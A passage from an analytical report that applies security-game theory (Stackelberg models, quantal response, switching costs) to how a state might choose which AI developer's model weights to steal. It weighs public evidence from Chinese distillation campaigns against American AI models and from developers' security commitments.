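| **Leader plays *b*** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

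The leader always earns 1 more from *a* than from *b*. A follower who can't see the leader's strategy therefore expects *a* and plays *c*, and the leader gets 1. If the follower can see it, the leader's best strategy is to play *a* and *b* half the time each. The follower then expects 0.5 from either *c* or *d* and breaks the tie in favour of *d*, which gives the leader 2.5. But if the leader plays this mixture when the follower can't see it, the follower plays *c* and the leader gets 0.5.

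This problem does not arise in security games when the attacker strikes a single target and the defender can assign guards flexibly.

1. **The attacker can't see the schedule.** Suppose the schedule leaves the attacker's best targets more attractive than they need to be. Another schedule would then protect all of those targets better, and the defender would switch to it. A schedule in a Nash equilibrium must therefore make the attacker's highest payoff as low as possible. Korzhyk and colleagues show that every schedule that does this is also part of some equilibrium.
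2. **The attacker can see the schedule.** The same switch might now send the attack to a target where the defender loses more. The defender can prevent this by taking back a little of the extra protection, so that the old best targets stay slightly more attractive than the others. The attack then goes where it went before but meets better protection. So the best visible schedule also makes the attacker's highest payoff as low as possible.

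The second part requires the defender to be able to remove protection from one target without affecting others. Korzhyk and colleagues call this condition "subsets of schedules are schedules", meaning that a guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group. Airport patrols meet it because each guard protects one terminal at a time, but air marshals don't because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. In principle the marshal could travel home as an ordinary passenger, but attackers would have to believe that he wouldn't intervene in a hijacking.

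In one example of what can go wrong, there are four targets, and one guard can protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| | Attacker's payoff, guarded / unguarded | Defender's payoff, guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 2 / 5 | 10 / 9 |
| **Target 2** | 3 / 4 | −2 / −3 |
| **Targets 3 and 4, each** | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

The defender wants the attacker to strike target 1. If the attacker is watching, the guard spends half the time at targets 1 and 2, which makes each worth 3.5 to the attacker. Under the tie-breaking rule, the attacker strikes target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker isn't watching, time spent at targets 3 and 4 is wasted, because nobody will attack them. The guard therefore stays at targets 1 and 2, the attacker expects this and strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2.

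Such conflicts were rare in the random games that Korzhyk and colleagues generated. With one attack and schedules covering two or three targets, fewer than 6% of games had a conflict, and the share fell to zero when the defender had many schedules.

An earlier example showed that conflicts also arise when the attacker makes two attacks, and a second example shows why. Suppose one guard protects three targets. Attacking target 1 gains the attacker 3 if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded, and the defender loses 11 or 10, respectively. Attacking target 2 or 3 gains the attacker 2 if it is unguarded, and the defender loses 3. If it is guarded, the attacker gains nothing and the defender loses nothing. With one attack, the defender's best schedule puts the guard at target 1 two thirds of the time, whether or not the attacker observes the schedule.

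When the attacker cannot see the schedule, it is stable only if the guard is equally useful at every target. A guard prevents a loss of 1 at target 1 and of 3 at each of the other two, so the attacker must strike target 1 three times as often as each of the others. With one attack, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With two attacks, the probability for target 1 would have to be 1.2, which is impossible. The guard is then always more useful at target 2 or 3, so the defender leaves target 1 unguarded and the attacker strikes it every time. The defender expects to lose 12.5, compared with 5 when the attacker can see the schedule.

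The planner's split from the previous section lowered the state's expected take from every developer to 2.0. If the state has only one operation, the theorem implies that this split would remain an equilibrium choice even if the state couldn't see it. In that equilibrium, the state attacks each developer a third of the time. The theorem doesn't settle whether hardening by A alone causes displacement, because that depends on what the state knows as well as on what the defender should do.

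Korzhyk and colleagues also propose a model in which the attacker sees the schedule only with some probability. A schedule that is right both with and without observation is also right at any probability in between. However, an attacker in their model who doesn't see the schedule still works out the defender's strategy correctly, unlike the state above that kept its old estimate of A. A state that knew A's budget and the threats A worried about might guess, without seeing any sign of it, that A had hardened.

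Poor observation can also weaken the advantage of committing first. Bagwell (1995), cited by Korzhyk and colleagues, questioned the value of committing to a definite action when the follower sees it imperfectly. A follower that is sure what the leader will do dismisses any surprising observation as an error, so the leader gains little by doing something else. Later research found that leaders who commit to a mixed strategy keep their advantage. That finding helps airports more than developers, whose security measures mostly stay fixed.

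### Security that changes during the attack

The model also assumes that security stays the same after the state chooses a target. An operation against a well-protected developer may take a year or more, during which the developer will repair flaws, hire staff and release new AI models. The state therefore has to predict the security it will meet as well as observe current security.

If A hardens after the state has started an operation that it can't redirect, the hardening causes no displacement, and the expected number of thefts falls from 0.3 to 0.1. But if A can easily relax its security, it could save money by doing so once the state has prepared to attack B, and a state that expects this may wait. A new secure data centre is hard to undo, whereas a company can move its security staff to other work within days. Lasting measures are therefore more likely both to displace attacks and to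 deter them.

When the state attacks repeatedly, displacement is partly a matter of delay. Suppose the state runs one operation a year, always against the most attractive model it doesn't yet have, and nobody releases a new model. If each operation against a target has a 0.3 chance of success, the state takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, years to steal that model and then moves on to the next.

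| Developer | Average years until theft, if A doesn't harden | If A hardens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 13.9 |
| B | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| C | 7.3 | 3.9 |

A's hardening delays the theft of its model by more than ten years, by which time the model would be worthless, and brings forward the thefts from B and C by more than three years each. If every developer instead released a new, equally valuable model each year, the state would face its original choice every year, and the one-year results would repeat.

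A state can also learn from its failures. Suppose A has hardened in secret and the state thinks there is a 20% chance of this. It estimates its chance of success against A at 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, so it attacks A. It learns little from a failure, because it expected to fail most of the time. Its estimate falls to 0.251 after one failure, 0.242 after two and 0.231 after three, and it moves to B only after the third. Secrecy has delayed the displacement by three operations, which together had a 27% chance of stealing A's model, compared with 66% if A had not hardened. A real state might move sooner, because a team that fails would probably find out what stopped it.

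Kar, Fang and colleagues, in *A Game of Thrones*, criticise earlier models of repeated security games for ignoring how attackers adapt to success and failure. *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (2015), by the same group, describes a model that predicts an attacker's next choice from its past results and from how similar an untried target is to those it already knows. A state that fails against developer A may likewise lower its estimate of its chances against any developer with similar defences. If it lowered its estimate for B from 0.4 to below 0.35, it would attack C instead.

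### What if the state chooses badly?

The usual alternative to a perfect best response is quantal response, in which better targets are more likely but not certain to be chosen. If *Uᵢ* is the attacker's expected payoff from target *i*, it attacks that target with probability

*qᵢ* = exp(*λ* × *Uᵢ*) ÷ the sum of exp(*λ* × *Uₖ*) over all targets *k*.

Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and *λ* measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in payoff. When *λ* is zero, the attacker picks at random. As *λ* grows without limit, the attacker's choice approaches a best response. Small mistakes are more common than large ones because the odds of choosing one target over another depend on the difference between their payoffs.

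*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) compared this model with perfect rationality in an online experiment based on the Los Angeles airport. Participants chose one of eight gates to attack, knowing that three had guards but not which three. The screen showed the probability of a guard at each gate, the reward for success and the penalty for getting caught. Seven sets of payoffs and ten ways of scheduling the guards made 70 games. Each participant played 40 of them, and between 80 and 91 people played each game. Participants took about 28 minutes and earned 50 cents plus a bonus that averaged $1.45.

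About seven in ten participants didn't choose the gate that a perfectly rational attacker would have picked. Quantal response predicted individual choices no better, because its most likely gate is also the one with the highest payoff. But it predicted the spread of choices across the gates much better, scoring about 0.2 on a measure where zero is a perfect prediction, compared with about 0.8 for perfect rationality. Guard schedules based on quantal response also protected the gates significantly better than the perfect-rationality schedule in six of the seven sets of payoffs.

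People may not even calculate expected payoffs. In the subjective-utility version of the model, the attacker instead adds up separate impressions of each target:

*Ûᵢ* = *w*₁ × coverage + *w*₂ × reward + *w*₃ × penalty.

This score replaces *Uᵢ* in the quantal response formula. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, estimated the weights from 33 people's choices in ten games, then tested the predictions on 100 other sets of payoffs. The predicted distribution of choices was statistically consistent with the actual one for 51% of those sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

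Nguyen and colleagues then tested defence strategies with 547 participants, who played 11,102 games. They also recruited 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. In all 22 sets of payoffs, the subjective-utility strategy did better against these experts than a strategy that assumed perfect rationality, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. The experts' estimated *λ* was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online workers, which means they chose somewhat better but still far from perfectly.

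The subjective-utility strategy had a smaller advantage over another cautious method, which limits the defender's losses from the attacker's mistakes without trying to predict them. Against the experts, the subjective-utility strategy did significantly better than that method in six sets of payoffs and significantly worse in three. The researchers had picked payoffs for which the newer methods produced different defender strategies, so the results don't show how much the choice of method would matter in a typical game.

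### Developers A, B and C with an imperfect attacker

The next table shows ordinary quantal response for a state with one operation, using the experts' *λ* of 0.91 and a *λ* of 5.

| | *λ* = 0.91, before → after | *λ* = 5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the state attacks A | 50% → 14% | 94% → under 1% |
| Chance that it attacks B | 29% → 49% | 5% → 82% |
| Chance that it attacks C | 22% → 37% | 1% → 18% |
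| Expected thefts | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.31 → 0.45 |
| State's expected take | 2.63 → 2.10 | 2.96 → 2.34 |

Displacement is now partial, since at the lower *λ* the state still attacks the hardened A about one time in seven, and the displaced attacks go to C as well as B. A state that makes mistakes steals more often than a perfectly rational one, because some of its mistakes lead it to the badly protected C, but the models it steals are less valuable on average.

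The jump at a success probability of 0.24 has disappeared too. The following table shows the expected number of thefts as A's security improves.

| Chance of success against A | Perfect best response | *λ* = 5 | *λ* = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

When *λ* is 5, even a modest improvement by A increases thefts, so stopping just short of that point would no longer help. But A's hardening would help if the state chose almost at random. In this example, it reduces expected thefts when *λ* is below about 0.44.

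The proof that hardening never raises the state's best payoff applies only to a state that finds its best plan. A state that sometimes chooses badly can gain when a poor target becomes harder to attack, because it then attacks that target less often. When *λ* is 5 and A has already hardened, perfect security at A would raise the state's expected payoff from 2.344 to 2.345. The effect is tiny because the state already hardly ever attacks A.

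The subjective-utility version changes the results more. With the weights Nguyen and colleagues estimated for the intelligence experts, the state is already most likely to attack C, and the probability rises from 58% to 80% when A hardens. The expected number of thefts rises from 0.54 to 0.63. The experts gave more weight to the chance of a guard than an expected-payoff calculation would, which makes the weakest developer more attractive than the value of its model justifies. Yang and colleagues noticed a similar preference among their volunteers, about a tenth of whom chose a barely guarded gate with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10.

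### What can volunteers reveal about an intelligence service?

The volunteers spent less than a minute on each game and were paid a few cents. An intelligence service can spend months comparing developers, and several people will check the reasoning before it commits a hundred staff. Its choices are probably more consistent than those of the Israeli experts, who also played as individuals. But the participants knew every probability and payoff, which no state does. A large organisation also has its own sources of error, such as a department that favours the target it already knows.

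The estimates of *λ* don't transfer easily either. If every payoff in a game doubles, the same behaviour implies half the *λ*, so an estimate applies only at the payoff scale of the original experiment. The example's valuations, which go up to 10, are similar in size to the payoffs in those experiments, but their units are arbitrary. *Beyond Best Response* (2026), which applies quantal response to attacks on computer networks, also borrows its values of *λ* from studies of physical security. Its discussion acknowledges this, and also that the gains are modest and the attacker doesn't learn. It reports that errors matter mainly when several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, as B and C nearly are once A has hardened.

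*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) describes experiments with more suitable participants, skilled attackers who spent two eight-hour days breaking into a simulated company network. But their task was to attack one organisation, not to choose among several.

Another reason to use quantal response doesn't depend on volunteers. An outsider doesn't know the state's valuations or its exact chances of success, so even a perfectly rational choice can look partly random. On this view, *λ* measures the outsider's ignorance rather than the state's mistakes, and a government with good intelligence could use a higher value. This seems the better interpretation for states. It supports treating displacement as probabilistic, but it doesn't establish which *λ* to use.

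### The cost of changing targets

A state that already has people and tools in place at A would have to start again at B. Suppose moving lowers the state's payoff by *s*. When A hardens its security, the state moves only if its expected take from B, 2.4 minus *s*, is more than what it can still expect from A.

| Cost of moving | State leaves A if its chance there is below | Expected thefts after A hardens to 0.1 |
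|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

If the cost is above 1.4, the state keeps attacking A and usually fails, so A's hardening cuts the expected number of thefts by two thirds. A smaller cost also helps, because A can harden further before the state switches targets. At a cost of 1.0, for example, A could cut the state's chance of success to 0.15 and the state would still attack A.

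Effort already spent can keep a rational state on a hardened target. Suppose an operation costs 2 and the state has already spent 1.5 of that on A. Finishing the operation against the hardened A costs another 0.5 and brings in 1.0, for a net gain of 0.5. Starting on B costs 2 and brings in 2.4, for a net gain of 0.4. The state stays with A, although it would choose B if it were starting afresh. If it already has an agent inside A, it may also have a better chance of success there than an outsider would, which is another reason to stay.

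People sometimes go further and continue a project because of what they have already spent, even when finishing it will cost more than it brings in. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) includes this sunk-cost fallacy in its model of hackers and proposes that defenders look for signs of it. If officials who had spent years on A behaved this way, hardening A would displace even fewer attacks. But a service that regularly reviews its operations might be less prone to the fallacy than a lone hacker.

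The loss from moving matters less the more operations the state plans, because the state bears it once and can benefit repeatedly. If new models keep arriving, B offers 1.4 more than the hardened A in every later operation. A state that would lose 1.5 by moving stays with A if it plans only one more operation, but moves to B if it plans two.

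## What do recorded attempts on AI developers say about the model's inputs?

Nobody can estimate the game's inputs by counting past thefts, because the public record contains no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found none as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. The closest available evidence concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. American agencies and Anthropic published detailed accusations of distillation in 2026, but distillation differs from theft in ways that limit what it can reveal about a state's choice.

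Reuters was slightly less categorical at the end of September 2026, when Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reported that only a few cases of stolen weights had come to light. Those cases may have been leaks or involved lesser models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to obtain their weights. His request suggests that even Congress lacks a full count of such attempts.

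### Why an empty record proves little

A theft enters the public record only if someone notices it and someone discloses it. Since nothing goes missing, the developer may not notice, and if it does, it may keep quiet to avoid worrying customers and investors. A government that learned of the theft through its own spying may also keep quiet to protect its source. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese AI models with a classified annex, so Congress has some information on the subject that the public can't see.

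Suppose a state has run ten independent operations, each with success probability *p*, and each theft becomes public with probability *d*. The chance that the public has heard of no theft is

(1 − *p* × *d*)¹⁰.

The last column of the table shows how much an empty record should change the odds between *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.3, starting from even odds.

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Chance of an empty record if *p* is 0.1 | If *p* is 0.3 | Revised chance that *p* is 0.1 |
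|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 3% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% | 74% | 55% |

An empty record of thefts after ten operations would be strong evidence of good security if every theft became public, but almost no evidence if only one in ten did. Outsiders also don't know how many operations there were, and a state that had never tried to steal anything would leave the same empty record.

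A record with a few entries could also mislead people about which developer is easiest to steal from. Suppose A notices and reports half the thefts from it, while C, which has weaker monitoring, reports a tenth. An operation against A then adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 public thefts on average, and one against C adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. A would look about twice as vulnerable as C in the record, although an operation against C succeeds more than twice as often.

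There is more evidence of other espionage than of attempts to steal model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Both reports make attempts to steal weights more plausible, but neither provides a value for any of the game's inputs.

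### The distillation campaigns

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, in September 2026. According to the advisory, six Chinese firms had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

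The next table shows which families the agencies list for each firm. The details for Z.AI come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

| Firm | Period given | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
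| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Yes | Yes | – | – |

In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain the mismatch. A dash in the table means only that the agencies don't list that model family, and the firm may have used it without anyone noticing.

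When American officials made similar accusations in the spring, China's embassy in Washington denied them and said that Beijing took the protection of intellectual property very seriously, according to TechRadar. After the advisory, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

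Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three firms: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers campaigns by seven Chinese labs since then. Between May and July, Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and over 23 million by Moonshot. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) also lists DeepSeek, Z.AI and MiniMax among the seven.

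The growth since February may partly reflect better detection. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses and supports chip export controls, which it defends in its February report. The advisory gives Anthropic's account some outside support, although the agencies may have used information from the American companies. It seems well established that the campaigns took place, but the totals are less certain.

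### Did the firms have to choose one developer?

Every firm in the table used models from at least two developers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot used models from all four. In the running example, a state with three operations also targets more than one developer, while a state with one operation has to choose a single developer.

The six firms' distillation is weak evidence about the budget for stealing weights. A distiller pays for accounts and computing and can divide its requests among developers in any proportion, whereas an operation to steal weights can't be divided that way. The firms also have separate budgets, so their combined activity doesn't show how many operations one intelligence service could run.

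There is less evidence about states themselves, but it is more relevant. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* cites a European intelligence agency's estimate that the Chinese state has around 600,000 people working on intelligence and security. The 10,000 people that a hundred standard state operations might need are under 2% of that total. This supports the view that headcount isn't the limit, but it doesn't show how many top experts are available, because the total must include many people who could never break into an AI company.

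Anthropic also describes a spying campaign by a group it links to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, and used Claude at every stage. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If so, AI is already increasing the number of ordinary operations a state can run. But Anthropic doesn't list AI developers among the kinds of target. A state with many operations may still direct them at other targets, as in the earlier example of the weapons programme.

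The campaigns also don't show whether hardening one developer moves an attack to another. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group, also at Anthropic, which is displacement within one developer. Alibaba may have increased its use of GPT at the same time, but Anthropic can't see its rivals' traffic. The agencies recommend that developers, cloud companies and resellers compare what they see. This would help them stop campaigns and could also provide the first direct measurements of displacement between developers.

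### Which models did they want most?

Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other firms also used recent models. Moonshot took data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and Z.AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

An attacker with steep valuations, meaning one that values the best model far more than the next best, would make this switch, but so would a perfectly rational attacker that values the new model only slightly more, if both models are equally easy to reach. The switch therefore shows that MiniMax preferred the new model for part of its work and could change quickly, but not how strong the preference was. That matters because, in the running example, displacement happens only when the state values A's model at between about 1.3 and 4 times B's. The switch was also between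 two models from the same developer, whereas the game concerns a choice between developers.

Some of the evidence suggests that attackers' valuations differ less across developers. Less than half of MiniMax's traffic went to the new model. StepFun used small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini as well as larger ones, and Moonshot used GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. An attacker that cared only about the best model would have little reason to use the others.

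The agencies say the firms try to extract the best capabilities of each American model. For distillation, then, the values of different models to an attacker seem to add up or even complement one another. The values of stolen weights probably overlap more, because a thief can train one model on examples from several others but can't easily merge the weights of two different models. So we can't conclude from the distillation campaigns that a state would want every developer's weights.

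All six firms used Claude, five used GPT, three used Gemini and two used Grok. A target's popularity depends on *p* × *v*, and the counts can't separate the two, so they aren't a ranking of valuations. Claude may have been more useful for training, easier to reach at scale or better monitored.

Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, two of its most capable models, which the general public can't use. The firms surely had reasons to want these models, but they probably had almost no chance of getting access, so the expected gain from trying was close to zero however much they valued them. Restricting customer access doesn't stop a spy who can reach the weights, so such a model may still be an excellent target for theft even if it is a poor one for distillation.

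For a state that wants to catch up, the size of the gap is another clue to its valuations. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones on dozens of tests. By RAND's definition, a standard state operation can take up to a year, so a state that starts one today should care less about a developer's current model than about what the developer will have when the operation succeeds. That makes developers with a good record of staying ahead more attractive targets, even if another company has the best model now. 80,000 Hours also puts America's AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, so China might struggle to put several stolen models to wide use.

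### How closely does distillation resemble theft?

Companies carried out these campaigns, presumably to improve their products. An intelligence service might instead want a model for spying or weapons research, and it has to consider the risk of a diplomatic crisis as well as a blocked account. The Chinese government could share the companies' preferences, but the fact that it probably knows about the campaigns doesn't show that it does.

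A distiller also ends up with examples of a model's behaviour rather than its weights. According to a White House memorandum reported in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), distilled models don't match the full capabilities of the originals. Distillation may still be very valuable. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But that finding comes from politicians who want a tougher policy, and it is hard to say how well Chinese firms would have done without American outputs.

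Attackers also learn about defences more easily through distillation than through espionage. One lab sent Anthropic more than twelve thousand test requests to see what would work, then launched a larger campaign. A state can't measure its chance of success this way, because a spy risks exposure with every attempt. The distillers' quick reactions are therefore weak evidence that a state would notice when A strengthens its defences.

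Distillation could also reduce the value of a theft. Suppose it already gives the state 60% of what each model in the running example is worth. Theft then adds only the remaining 40%, and the expected takes from A, B and C fall from 3.0, 2.4 and 2.1 to 1.2, 0.96 and 0.84. If an operation costs 2, the state steals nothing. If A then blocks distillation completely, its model is worth the full 10 to a thief, the expected take from A returns to 3.0, and the state attacks A.

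No published case shows such a change of method. In written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, however, Mahmood described the methods that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives use against American AI as inherently escalatory. At their limit, he wrote, they would involve substantial support from China's national security services. Blocking distillation still has clear benefits, especially if the copies are dangerous. Anthropic found that a distilled model can provide dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training examples contain little on those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards don't carry over. A developer that blocks distillation should probably also protect its weights better.

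### How secure are the developers now?

Since *p* can't be estimated from past thefts, the alternative is to look at the developers' defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. It also cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

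More specific claims are rare. The 2025 claims by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Stein-Perlman's guess about OpenAI, are more than a year old, and none of them implies that a developer is secure against a leading state.

These public statements suggest that *p* may be low when a criminal group attacks one of the better protected developers, and is probably substantial when a leading state makes a serious attempt on any of them. They can't support a more exact estimate, because a security level describes which attackers a system should stop, not how often they get through. A commitment also describes what a company intends to do, so an outside test of its defences would be better evidence.

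Solving the game requires knowing how the developers compare, which is even harder to establish. Suppose an analyst knows only that the state's chance of success is between 0.1 and 0.5 at A and between 0.2 and 0.6 at B. With the valuations of 10 and 6, the expected take is between 1.0 and 5.0 at A and between 1.2 and 3.6 at B, so the analyst can't tell which developer the state would attack. Khanna also asked the five companies what they do to prevent weight theft. Full answers would allow a better comparison, though the companies have good reason not to publish them.

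### The evidence for each input

| Input | What the evidence suggests | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Past thefts of weights** | No confirmed public case. | Poor. Victims may not notice or disclose a theft. |
| **Attacker's budget** | Leading states can probably run enough standard operations to attack every frontier developer, but only a handful of top-priority ones. | Moderate for standard operations, which rest on RAND's estimates. Poor for top-priority ones. |
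| **Success probability, *p*** | Probably substantial for a leading state at every developer. The order of the developers is unclear. | Poor. It consists mainly of company claims and outsiders' judgements. |
| **Valuation, *v*** | Distillers move quickly to new models but still use older and smaller ones. | Good for the direction in distillation, poor for the size of the gaps, and indirect for theft. |
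| **Overlap between models** | Distillers combine several developers' models. Stolen weights probably overlap more. | Moderate for distillation. For theft it is an inference. |
| **Cost of switching** | MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic between two of Anthropic's models within a day. | Good for that case. No public figure exists for moving an espionage operation. |
| **What the attacker sees** | Distillers can test defences cheaply. A spy probably learns less and risks more. | Poor for theft. |
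| **Harm to society, *h*** | Distilled copies lose the original's safeguards, and a thief could remove them from stolen weights. | Moderate for the direction. There are no reliable figures for comparing developers. |
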